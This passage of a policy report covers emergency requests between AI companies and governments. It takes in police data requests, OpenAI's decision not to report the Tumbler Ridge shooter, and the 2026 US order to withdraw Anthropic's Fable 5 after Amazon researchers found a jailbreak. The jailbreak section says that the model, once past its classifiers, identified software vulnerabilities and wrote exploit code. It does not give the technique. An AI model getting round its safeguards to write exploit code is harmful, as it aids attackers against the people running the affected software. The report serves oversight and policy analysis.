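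The other two large developers, Google and xAI, are harder to assess. Google's rules for government requests apply to the whole company, and its totals do not show how many requests concern its Gemini chatbot. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) found no law enforcement policy for xAI, which makes Grok, among six companies' documents collected in October. xAI does hand over data, however. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that the FBI has used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts.

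Police may also need AI companies' emergency channels less than they need phone carriers'. A carrier is a more obvious place to ask for a missing person's location, and police can sometimes read a suspect's chats without the AI company's help. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave officers the passcode to a phone containing incriminating ChatGPT conversations.

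### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act applies to services that let users send and receive electronic communications, and to services that store or process data for the public. Congress wrote it in 1986 with email and rented computers in mind. Most lawyers who have written about chatbots think the Act covers chatbot services, but a federal judge recently found that OpenAI had failed to show that it does.

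Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar, argues that AI companies fit at least one of the two categories and that prompts and replies are the "contents" of communications, even though a chatbot user is not writing to another person. She says courts have treated a person's exchanges with a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, although only a computer answers. She also cites two surveillance law experts, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's legislative history that a message can count as a communication without a second person.

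The federal government seems to agree, since an investigator cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data. Pfefferkorn concedes that the investigator may have copied the wording from an older application. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* similarly argues that, in civil cases, the Act probably stops litigants from getting chats from an AI company by subpoena.

OpenAI cited the Act among its reasons for asking a federal court in Northern California to keep a user's chat logs sealed in a set of lawsuits. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). This doesn't settle whether the Act applies, because OpenAI may have been right but failed to prove it, and the dispute was about court records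 rather than a police request.

If the Act does not apply, neither does its ban on disclosure. An AI company could then give police data even without an emergency, subject to other privacy laws and its promises to users, but it would lose the Act's protection from lawsuits. Police would probably still need a warrant to compel disclosure of conversations. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarizes a panel in which lawyers argued that the Fourth Amendment requires one regardless of what the Act covers. OpenAI and Anthropic already use the Act's wording in their emergency clauses, so their practice might change little.

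### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The lawsuits in Corley's court concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees read the conversations, and some recommended contacting Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), which drew on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

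OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users did not detect.

On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

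The day after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI met with provincial officials in a meeting arranged before the shooting. According to the province, the company did not mention any concerns about the shooter. *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that one day later, OpenAI asked the province for contact information for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. OpenAI may not yet have connected the shooter with the banned account when the meeting took place. O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

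Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa later that month. He and other ministers threatened to change the law if the company did not improve, according to *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026). In a letter on February 26, two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and further work on the criteria for referrals. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

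OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring users to police by then. Several months earlier, it had asked experts in mental health, behavior and policing to help revise them. The new criteria allow for users who may be about to commit violence but have not discussed a target, means or time. If OpenAI made this change before February 10, reviewing the accounts it had banned for violence again might have led to a referral in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review.

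### Where the time went

The ban came in June, 225 to 254 days before the shooting. OpenAI has not given the exact date.

| Interval | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ban to shooting | 225 to 254 days | Decision not to refer |
| Shooting to request for a police contact | 2 days | Time to identify the user, or a delay in deciding to call |
| Request for a contact to written promise of direct contacts | 14 days | Political pressure and negotiation |

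OpenAI's decision not to contact police accounts for nearly all of the delay before the shooting. The flag and the human review worked, and nothing suggests that either was slow. A list of police contacts would have made no difference in June 2025, because OpenAI had decided against a referral. Even if finding the right RCMP officer had taken two days, a referral would have arrived more than seven months before the shooting.

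The missing contact would matter much more if a user threatened to attack that same evening. An employee in San Francisco would then have to work out which police force covers the user's town and persuade a duty officer that the call was genuine, and a named contact would save that time. But the failure in this case was in how OpenAI decided whom to report, which the promised contacts do not affect.

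A referral might not have prevented the shooting. Police would have received a user's descriptions of gun violence with no known date or target, much as the FBI did before the Evergreen High School shooting. But they would have had OpenAI's account information, which the investigators in Colorado spent 75 days trying to get.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Survivors, witnesses and the British Columbia government are suing the company for negligence. The complaints allege that OpenAI overruled its safety team, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI asked a court in October to review an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging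 B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs on December 8, which should help outsiders judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable.

### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a referral now happens. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context, including the user's earlier behavior. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk against "structured criteria", which it has not published. It notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Triage and the decision are likely to take longer in a referral than in an emergency request, because the company has to conclude from the conversation alone that someone is in danger, rather than check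 the claim of an officer who has already decided so.

From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred users to the police more than 200 times, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than two a day, or about 14 times the rate at which it received emergency requests in the first half of the year. The company did not publish an earlier figure for comparison, the countries involved, or the number of arrests. It said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, but 200 referrals could include many plots or very few. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

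OpenAI supported its claim with links to news reports, including one about a farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his questions without ChatGPT's replies. He was detained around June 20, so the referral probably isn't one of the 200.

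Going through the FBI adds a step, but American law may require one. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could give a foreign police force the user's name and IP address directly, but probably not the conversation. Police might therefore be able to identify a user through the direct contacts that O'Leary promised Canada sooner than they could read what the user wrote.

Anthropic also made a referral that became public that autumn. A woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told its chatbot Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says that monitoring software flagged the chat, an employee judged the threat credible, and the company told local police. She was prosecuted under a Florida law that makes a written threat of violence a second-degree felony. The sheriff said the woman had admitted using Claude like a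 "diary". Anthropic's decision was easier than the one OpenAI faced in June 2025, because the user had named both a target and a method.

### Who should set the threshold

American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but lets them choose whether to report threats of violence. Tammy Story's bill in Colorado would require social media companies to report threats. In Canada, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules after the shooting, arguing that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Osman reported in late February that federal ministers were drafting laws on privacy and online harms but had not decided whether to include chatbots. Taylor Owen, a member of the government's advisory panel, said that regulation should ensure compliance and that using it only as a threat was a mistake.

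Each AI company currently sets its own threshold for reporting users to police, and users cannot easily find out what it is. Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators read 27 public documents from six American companies. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks of harm to others and stated that people make the decision. However, its privacy policy is broader and allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property. None of the six companies published the specific facts that lead to a referral or promised to tell users after reporting them.

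| Company | Published grounds for disclosing a user's data unasked |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; also rights and property, in its privacy policy |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property or any person's safety |

The privacy objection is that people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. A reviewer can mistake fiction, jokes or anger for a plan. The user may then face the police, as in Florida, where the charge is for the words themselves. Cheon and colleagues question whether text written only to an AI meets the definition of a threat in laws written on the assumption that another person could see it. They propose that a judge review any attempt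 to punish a user for the conversation itself, though police could still use it as evidence of other crimes.

They also worry that people who need help will say less if they think the police may read it. Their evidence comes from studies of government surveillance. For example, fewer people read Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. These studies make the effect plausible for chatbots, but nobody has shown that referrals to police cause it.

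Eby answers such concerns by saying that the people of Tumbler Ridge suffer when a company's threshold is too high. The case also shows a weakness in OpenAI's rule of referring only imminent threats. In June 2025 the attack was about eight months away, so OpenAI could have been right that it was not imminent and still missed it. Cheon and colleagues would therefore allow a narrow exception when a conversation reveals concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, and a person has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could carry it out.

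Whether that exception would have covered the banned account depends on what the user wrote. The conversations that OpenAI flagged in June 2025 described scenarios of gun violence, which might not count as preparation. In November *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had also advised the shooter on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, according to The Canadian Press. That is closer to preparation, but the exception would have applied in June 2025 only if she had discussed the device on the first account. OpenAI estimates that its new, looser criteria would cover the account, but they also leave more to its reviewers' judgment. More of the people they report are likely to be harmless, and without figures on how many referrals turned out to be justified, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria are worth the additional reports of harmless people.

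## How long it took to withdraw an AI model in June 2026

Most urgent exchanges between AI companies and the authorities concern individual users, but on Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government demanded that Anthropic fix or withdraw two models it had released that Tuesday. By about 10 p.m. Eastern time, the company had switched off both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of one of the most capable AI models. Public notices give close timings for the last hours of that day, but Anthropic and the government disagree about much of what came before.

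### The release and the warning

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organizations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help a hacker.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

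The government learned of the jailbreak on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Jassy's warning may not have been pure chance, since *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

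### June 12, hour by hour

The most reliable times come from notices that companies posted as events happened. Anthropic's status page, where it announces faults, recorded the suspension at 12:50 a.m. UTC on June 13, or 8:50 p.m. Eastern on June 12. The copy in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) has no time zone, but IsDown (2026), an outage tracker, lists the same entry in UTC. Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to Anthropic's models, posted a notice 36 minutes later, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The 5:21 p.m. entry is from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

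| Eastern time | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to pull the models | An administration official, in Axios |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out | Calculated from the 1 p.m. call |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive | Anthropic |
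| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page | IsDown |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Pingoru |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Users lost access about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call and a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. Whether the call or the directive counts as the request, the withdrawal took much longer than the 30 to 70 minutes that a large company probably needs to answer a simple emergency police data request.

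The end point is also slightly uncertain. Anthropic headed its 8:50 p.m. notice "We've suspended access", which suggests that it may already have removed the models from its own website and apps. If so, it did this within three hours and 29 minutes of the directive. People using the models through Amazon probably kept access for longer, since Amazon's notice describes a request to revoke access and does not confirm that Amazon had finished doing so.

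### Two accounts of the phone calls

Officials say Anthropic brought the order on itself. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that the whole effort took about 24 hours. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Nolan adds that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

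Anthropic describes receiving an ultimatum without an explanation. A source at the company told Axios that the 1 p.m. caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no further details. According to an account in Nolan, the company had received no earlier word of such a threat. Anthropic's public statement says that the directive contained no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

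Both accounts could be largely true. Officials may have spent the morning urging Anthropic to deal with a jailbreak but not called it a national security threat until 1 p.m. Amodei agreed to talk and argued that the flaw was narrow. An official who wanted the model offline could fairly have heard that as a refusal.

The complaint about missing details is stronger for the reasons behind the order than for the flaw itself. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. But it apparently did not know why the government considered the flaw an emergency. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, although the evidence is unclear. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access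 in their conversations. If officials withheld that suspicion, Amodei was arguing about how dangerous the jailbreak might be with people who suspected that someone had already used it.

Most of the public evidence on the flaw's severity favors Anthropic. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the questions put to the model were the kind that people defending computer systems ask. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The officials' case rests more on caution. They believed that Mythos was more dangerous than any other model on the market, and an early bypass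 of Fable's safeguards, even a minor one, could be a reason to doubt the rest. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

### Persuading, deciding and switching off

The nine hours after the 1 p.m. call include three kinds of work, and only rough limits are possible for each.

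Officials were trying to persuade Anthropic for at least part of the four hours and 21 minutes between that call and the directive. If their account is right, they had already been trying for hours before the call. Some of the effort went into finding the right person. Digital Today, crediting Politico, reports that it took about an hour and 15 minutes for Amodei to take the government's call, and that three more calls followed. Verizon took about as long to handle the whole Louisiana request.

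It is unknown how long the government spent deciding. The directive arrived less than three hours after the 90-minute deadline ended, which is very fast for an unprecedented order. But Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5, so some of the legal work may predate Amazon's warning. The day between the warning and the directive may therefore understate how long it takes to prepare such an order from scratch.

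After 5:21 p.m., Anthropic also had to work out what the directive required, conclude that it could comply only by cutting off everyone, and write a public statement, which its status notice linked to at 8:50 p.m. Nobody has disclosed when the engineers received their instructions. They may have prepared the shutdown during the afternoon and waited for a decision, or started from scratch in the evening.

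The technical work therefore took between a few minutes and four hours and 39 minutes. The visible part, from the status notice to about 10 p.m., lasted around 70 minutes. If the whole switch-off needed 70 minutes, a 90-minute deadline left Anthropic about 20 minutes to decide whether to withdraw a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials also offered the option of fixing the flaw, but that was not realistic in 90 minutes, because the eventual fix took more than two weeks to train, test and agree on.

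These figures describe one case, and the parties' relationship probably affected every stage of it. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply-chain risk". Mutual distrust may have lengthened the calls, while the directive's threat of criminal and civil penalties probably shortened the stages that followed. A company on good terms with the government could agree much sooner, but it might also take longer to act on a request that carried no penalty.

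### Why an order about foreign nationals ended access for everyone

The directive required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. The restriction on foreign nationals follows from the "deemed export" principle in American export rules, which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as exporting it.

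Blocking connections from abroad, which companies do routinely, would have met only part of this order. A French engineer using Fable 5 in Chicago has an American internet address and perhaps an American bank card, so an ordinary account would not show that the engineer is French. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Checking every user's passport would have taken far longer than an evening, and any mistake in the meantime could have broken the law.

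Anthropic had approved each organization that used Mythos 5, but approving a bank or a software company does not establish the nationality of each employee who uses the model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, many of whom needed the models for their work.

The company had to disable only two models, and all its others, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a company could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but it would have to collect proof of citizenship from every user.

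Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told *Fortune* that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers it relied on were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same evening, so the models went offline without a court having to rule.

### Eighteen days offline

Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days. It then stayed offline for more than eighteen days because the government had to be satisfied before allowing it back.

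Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and were due to meet Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick as part of the negotiations that succeeded. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei's hands-off role reduced friction. That fits the view of some officials, quoted by Axios, that poor communication had contributed to the crisis.

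On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 30 his department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The restart took longer than the shutdown, although this time Anthropic could set its own pace.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick attached to the decision. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to the older Opus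 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The order was based on nationality, but nationality seems to have played little part in the settlement. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. This suggests that officials wanted a repair and used an export rule because it was the quickest power available to them.

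### What the two sides arranged for next time

The government already had contacts at Anthropic in June. The company says it had worked for ten weeks with the National Cyber Director's office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies, and for nearly two years on testing models before release. According to a source close to the company, it had also told the government about the June 9 launch several times and heard no objection. But Axios had earlier reported, in an article quoted by 9to5Mac, that the administration tried and failed to stop the release. The public record contains no procedure for an urgent restriction, such as a duty officer on each side, an agreed test of severity, or a way to settle a disagreement within hours.

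Some of these gaps are now smaller. Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify "appropriate government counterparts", to give officials early access to its most capable models, and to assign staff to work beside government testers. It is also creating a team to monitor, at all hours, the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, it will start deploying provisional countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

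Anthropic is drafting the severity test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, since other models could do the same. If the government had accepted that scale in advance, Friday's calls might have been about test results, which CAISI could have checked. But officials would still have had to trust the tests, and a company that helps write the scale has an interest in low scores.

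Most of these promises concern information that Anthropic will send to the government. They cover an official's request to take a model offline only by implication. The published terms include no named contact, reply deadline or appeal procedure. Wingrove and Metz cite a person familiar with the talks who said that the two sides were working on a framework for such situations, so a fuller private agreement may exist or follow.

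The administration can also avoid switching off a model by asking the company to restrict its release. In late June, at officials' request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to selected customers whom the government had approved. Restricting a model before release interrupts nobody's work and needs no emergency engineering, but the government has to spot the danger in advance, which it did not do with Fable 5.

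### Other timed changes to deployed models

Other cases better show how long the engineering takes when a company is not also arguing with a government. In late April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It first changed the written instructions that steer the model as a stopgap, then began returning users to the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. That is several times longer than Anthropic needed in June 2026, but OpenAI was replacing the model most of its users relied on, while Anthropic's customers could fall back on models already running.

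OpenAI made a faster repair that summer after CAISI, a government institute, reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI was already testing OpenAI's products by agreement, so the company did not need to check who was reporting the flaws or why. Because the time is given in business days, the repair may have taken a few hours or included a whole night.

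Two faults in Anthropic's service show how quickly it can change who can use a model. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) records that on July 17 an error stopped some users from selecting Fable 5 unless they had usage credits, which they did not need. Anthropic applied a fix 16 minutes after its first notice. Pingoru also records that on June 9, the day of the launch, Fable was missing from the menu in a desktop program, and that fix took an hour and 52 minutes. In both cases Anthropic was restoring access rather than removing it, and its engineers may have noticed the fault before posting a notice.

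| Change | Time taken | Clock starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 credit error, July 2026 | 16 minutes | Anthropic's first notice |
| Fable missing from a menu, June 2026 | 1 hour 52 minutes | Anthropic's first notice |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 4 hours 39 minutes | Receipt of the directive |
| ChatGPT Agent flaws, 2025 | Within one business day | CAISI's report |
| ChatGPT update reversed, April 2025 | About 24 hours | Start of the rollback |

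Changing an access setting can take minutes, while replacing a model that millions of people are using can take a day. Removing a model probably takes closer to minutes than a day if the company has another one ready and controls every place where customers can reach it. Anthropic did not control all of those places in June. It had to ask Amazon to revoke access, and it also sold Fable 5 through Google and Microsoft.

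Some weeks before the launch, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecom company's access to an earlier Mythos model because officials suspected the firm of ties to China. This was the closest thing to a cooperative restriction. A source close to Anthropic told *Fortune* that Anthropic cut off access quickly. The White House says it had threatened export controls, while Anthropic's side says it acted without any such threat. The request named one customer, as an emergency disclosure request names one account, and nobody else lost access. Neither side has published how many hours it took.

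## Could the same channel carry a request to restrict an AI model?

The channel could carry some restriction requests. When officials asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecom company, they named one customer, much as police name one account in an emergency disclosure request, and nobody else lost service. Withdrawing a model from everyone differs at almost every stage.

### Disclosure and restriction compared

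| | Emergency disclosure request | Request to restrict an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Any of thousands of police forces, or another public authority | So far, senior federal officials |
| Authority | Section 2702 lets the company agree | No dedicated law; export controls in June 2026 |
| What the company has to check | The officer's identity and the danger to a person | The official's identity and powers, and technical evidence about the model |
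| Who can say yes | An analyst, with a lawyer's help if needed | A safety team for one account, senior executives for a whole model |
| Users affected | Usually one | From one to hundreds of millions |
| Can the company undo it? | No, because police have already seen the data | Yes, if the company runs the model itself |
| Cost of a mistake | A stalker gets an address, or a victim waits too long | Customers lose a service, or an attack continues |

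A company can reasonably block a user on thinner evidence than it would need to hand over that user's messages, because it can restore a wrongly blocked account the next morning but cannot take back an address it has sent to a stalker. Blocking alerts the user, however, so an AI company would first have to ask whether that would disrupt an investigation, as the Dutch authority does before it orders a removal.

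When a request would restrict a whole model, the number of people affected matters more than how easily the company can reverse the restriction. Bracy quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that British hospitals were piloting Anthropic's model when it went offline. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the directive on June 23. It told the court that losing access was making its business less viable, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

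### What carries over

Known contacts would save time in both cases. In June, a duty officer could have answered the government's first call in seconds but would still have had to find Amodei.

Verifying who sent a request should be easier for restrictions than for data, because only a few agencies have any reason to ask for a restriction. A company could keep the phone numbers of a dozen officials, whereas the team that answers data requests has to deal with about 18,000 American police jurisdictions. But a forged restriction request could do far more damage, because withdrawing a model would interrupt the work of everyone using it. Criminals already send forged data requests from hacked police accounts, so an email from a genuine government address should never be enough.

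The big social networks have staff on duty all night to handle emergency police requests, but AI companies receive so few that their teams have had little practice. For requests to restrict a model, the round-the-clock team that Anthropic is creating to watch for reports of jailbreaks may be a better starting point than the team that handles its police requests.

A standard form would need different questions. EU orders to remove terrorist content within an hour work partly because each one contains an exact web address. The nearest equivalent for a model is the set of prompts that produces the dangerous output, which the company's engineers can then try. The form should also ask for the legal basis, whether anyone is already exploiting the problem, and what would end the restriction. The June settlement left that last question open. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI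 Shutdown Authority*, points out that the government published no standard for what triggered its action or what later satisfied it.

Logs would have helped in June too, because the government presented its evidence verbally and the two sides still disagree about what officials said on the phone.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish counts of emergency data requests and could do the same for requests to restrict a model. Companies' disclosure about restriction requests is uneven even for ordinary content. Ranking Digital Rights' *F5a. Process for responding to government demands to restrict content or accounts* scores companies on how clearly they explain that process. Alphabet, Apple and X score 100%, Microsoft 54% and Meta 46%. Amazon, whose cloud service had to revoke access to Anthropic's models in June, scores zero.

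### What does not carry over

Section 2702 does not empower the government to make a company block a user or withdraw a product, and its companion provisions protect companies only from lawsuits over disclosures. A company can usually block an account under its own terms of service, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's. If it withdraws a whole model at an official's request, it has to rely on its contracts when customers complain.

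The government therefore used a power from trade law. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export license, and has done so fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this the most likely basis for the June order and finds it plausible on its face. But he doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

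A company analyst who answers police requests can extract an account's login records but cannot switch off a product. Withdrawing a model takes engineers who control the servers, executives who accept the commercial loss, and cooperation from any cloud company that sells access. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith warns that building a kill switch is costly and that existing systems don't necessarily include one.

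Emergency data requests and requests to restrict an AI model differ most in the nature of the emergency. In the Louisiana arson case, Verizon could rely on a signed form that described a danger to life. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and a badge number or sworn form can't settle that kind of dispute.

Maldonado would require the government to show, before it restricts an American model, that the capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model because its developer publishes the files needed to run it. This requirement would prevent restrictions that only push users to another model. It would also be slow, because the alternatives have to be tested, and it could let each developer defend a dangerous capability by pointing out that other models have it too.

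Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because copies on other people's computers keep working after a website deletes the file. The developer has no logs of what happens on those computers, so a disclosure request would fail too. Maldonado concludes that governments have to evaluate these models before publication. The nearly 80 security specialists who protested against the June order estimated that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. If they are right, restricting an American model would provide months of protection at most, unless the capability depends on something that only the American company has.

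### Using the existing response team

The simplest design would let officials use the same entry point as the police. The analyst on duty would verify the official and could block a single account, but would call an engineer to restrict a dangerous capability or an executive to restrict a whole model.

Much of the channel already exists, so a government would not have to maintain a second list of contacts. One emergency also often requires both disclosing data and restricting a model. Suppose an agency learns that someone is using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack on a hospital that could kill patients. In response to one call, the company could block the account, preserve its logs and, if the Stored Communications Act applies, disclose the data under section 2702.

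The first person to answer would usually be a specialist in subpoenas, with no training to judge whether a jailbreak is serious. If that person passed everything upwards, the team would add little more than an extra step. Access would also need to be restricted. OpenAI takes data requests through Kodex, whose network includes 15,000 government agencies. The company would have to limit a restriction form on that portal to a short list of national agencies, because opening it to the whole network would invite requests from police forces with no authority over AI models and give criminals more accounts they could steal to reach the form.

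### A separate security channel

In another design, the government's technical experts contact the company's security team directly. CAISI and OpenAI have already used this approach successfully to repair ChatGPT Agent.

Maldonado wants a similar process modeled on software security. The government would tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed time to repair its safeguards, and regulators would step in only if the repair failed. Rasser goes further, proposing a new agency, built around CAISI, that could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and then order a temporary remedy. That remedy might be only a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, or temporary restrictions on access for a dangerous capability behind weak safeguards. The agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

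Rasser expects 72 hours to be enough because reviewers would test one specific claim against results they already held. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But three days is far too long if attackers are already using the flaw. In June, the government issued a directive about a day after Amazon's warning. A security channel would need a provisional step, such as blocking the suspicious accounts, while the review continued.

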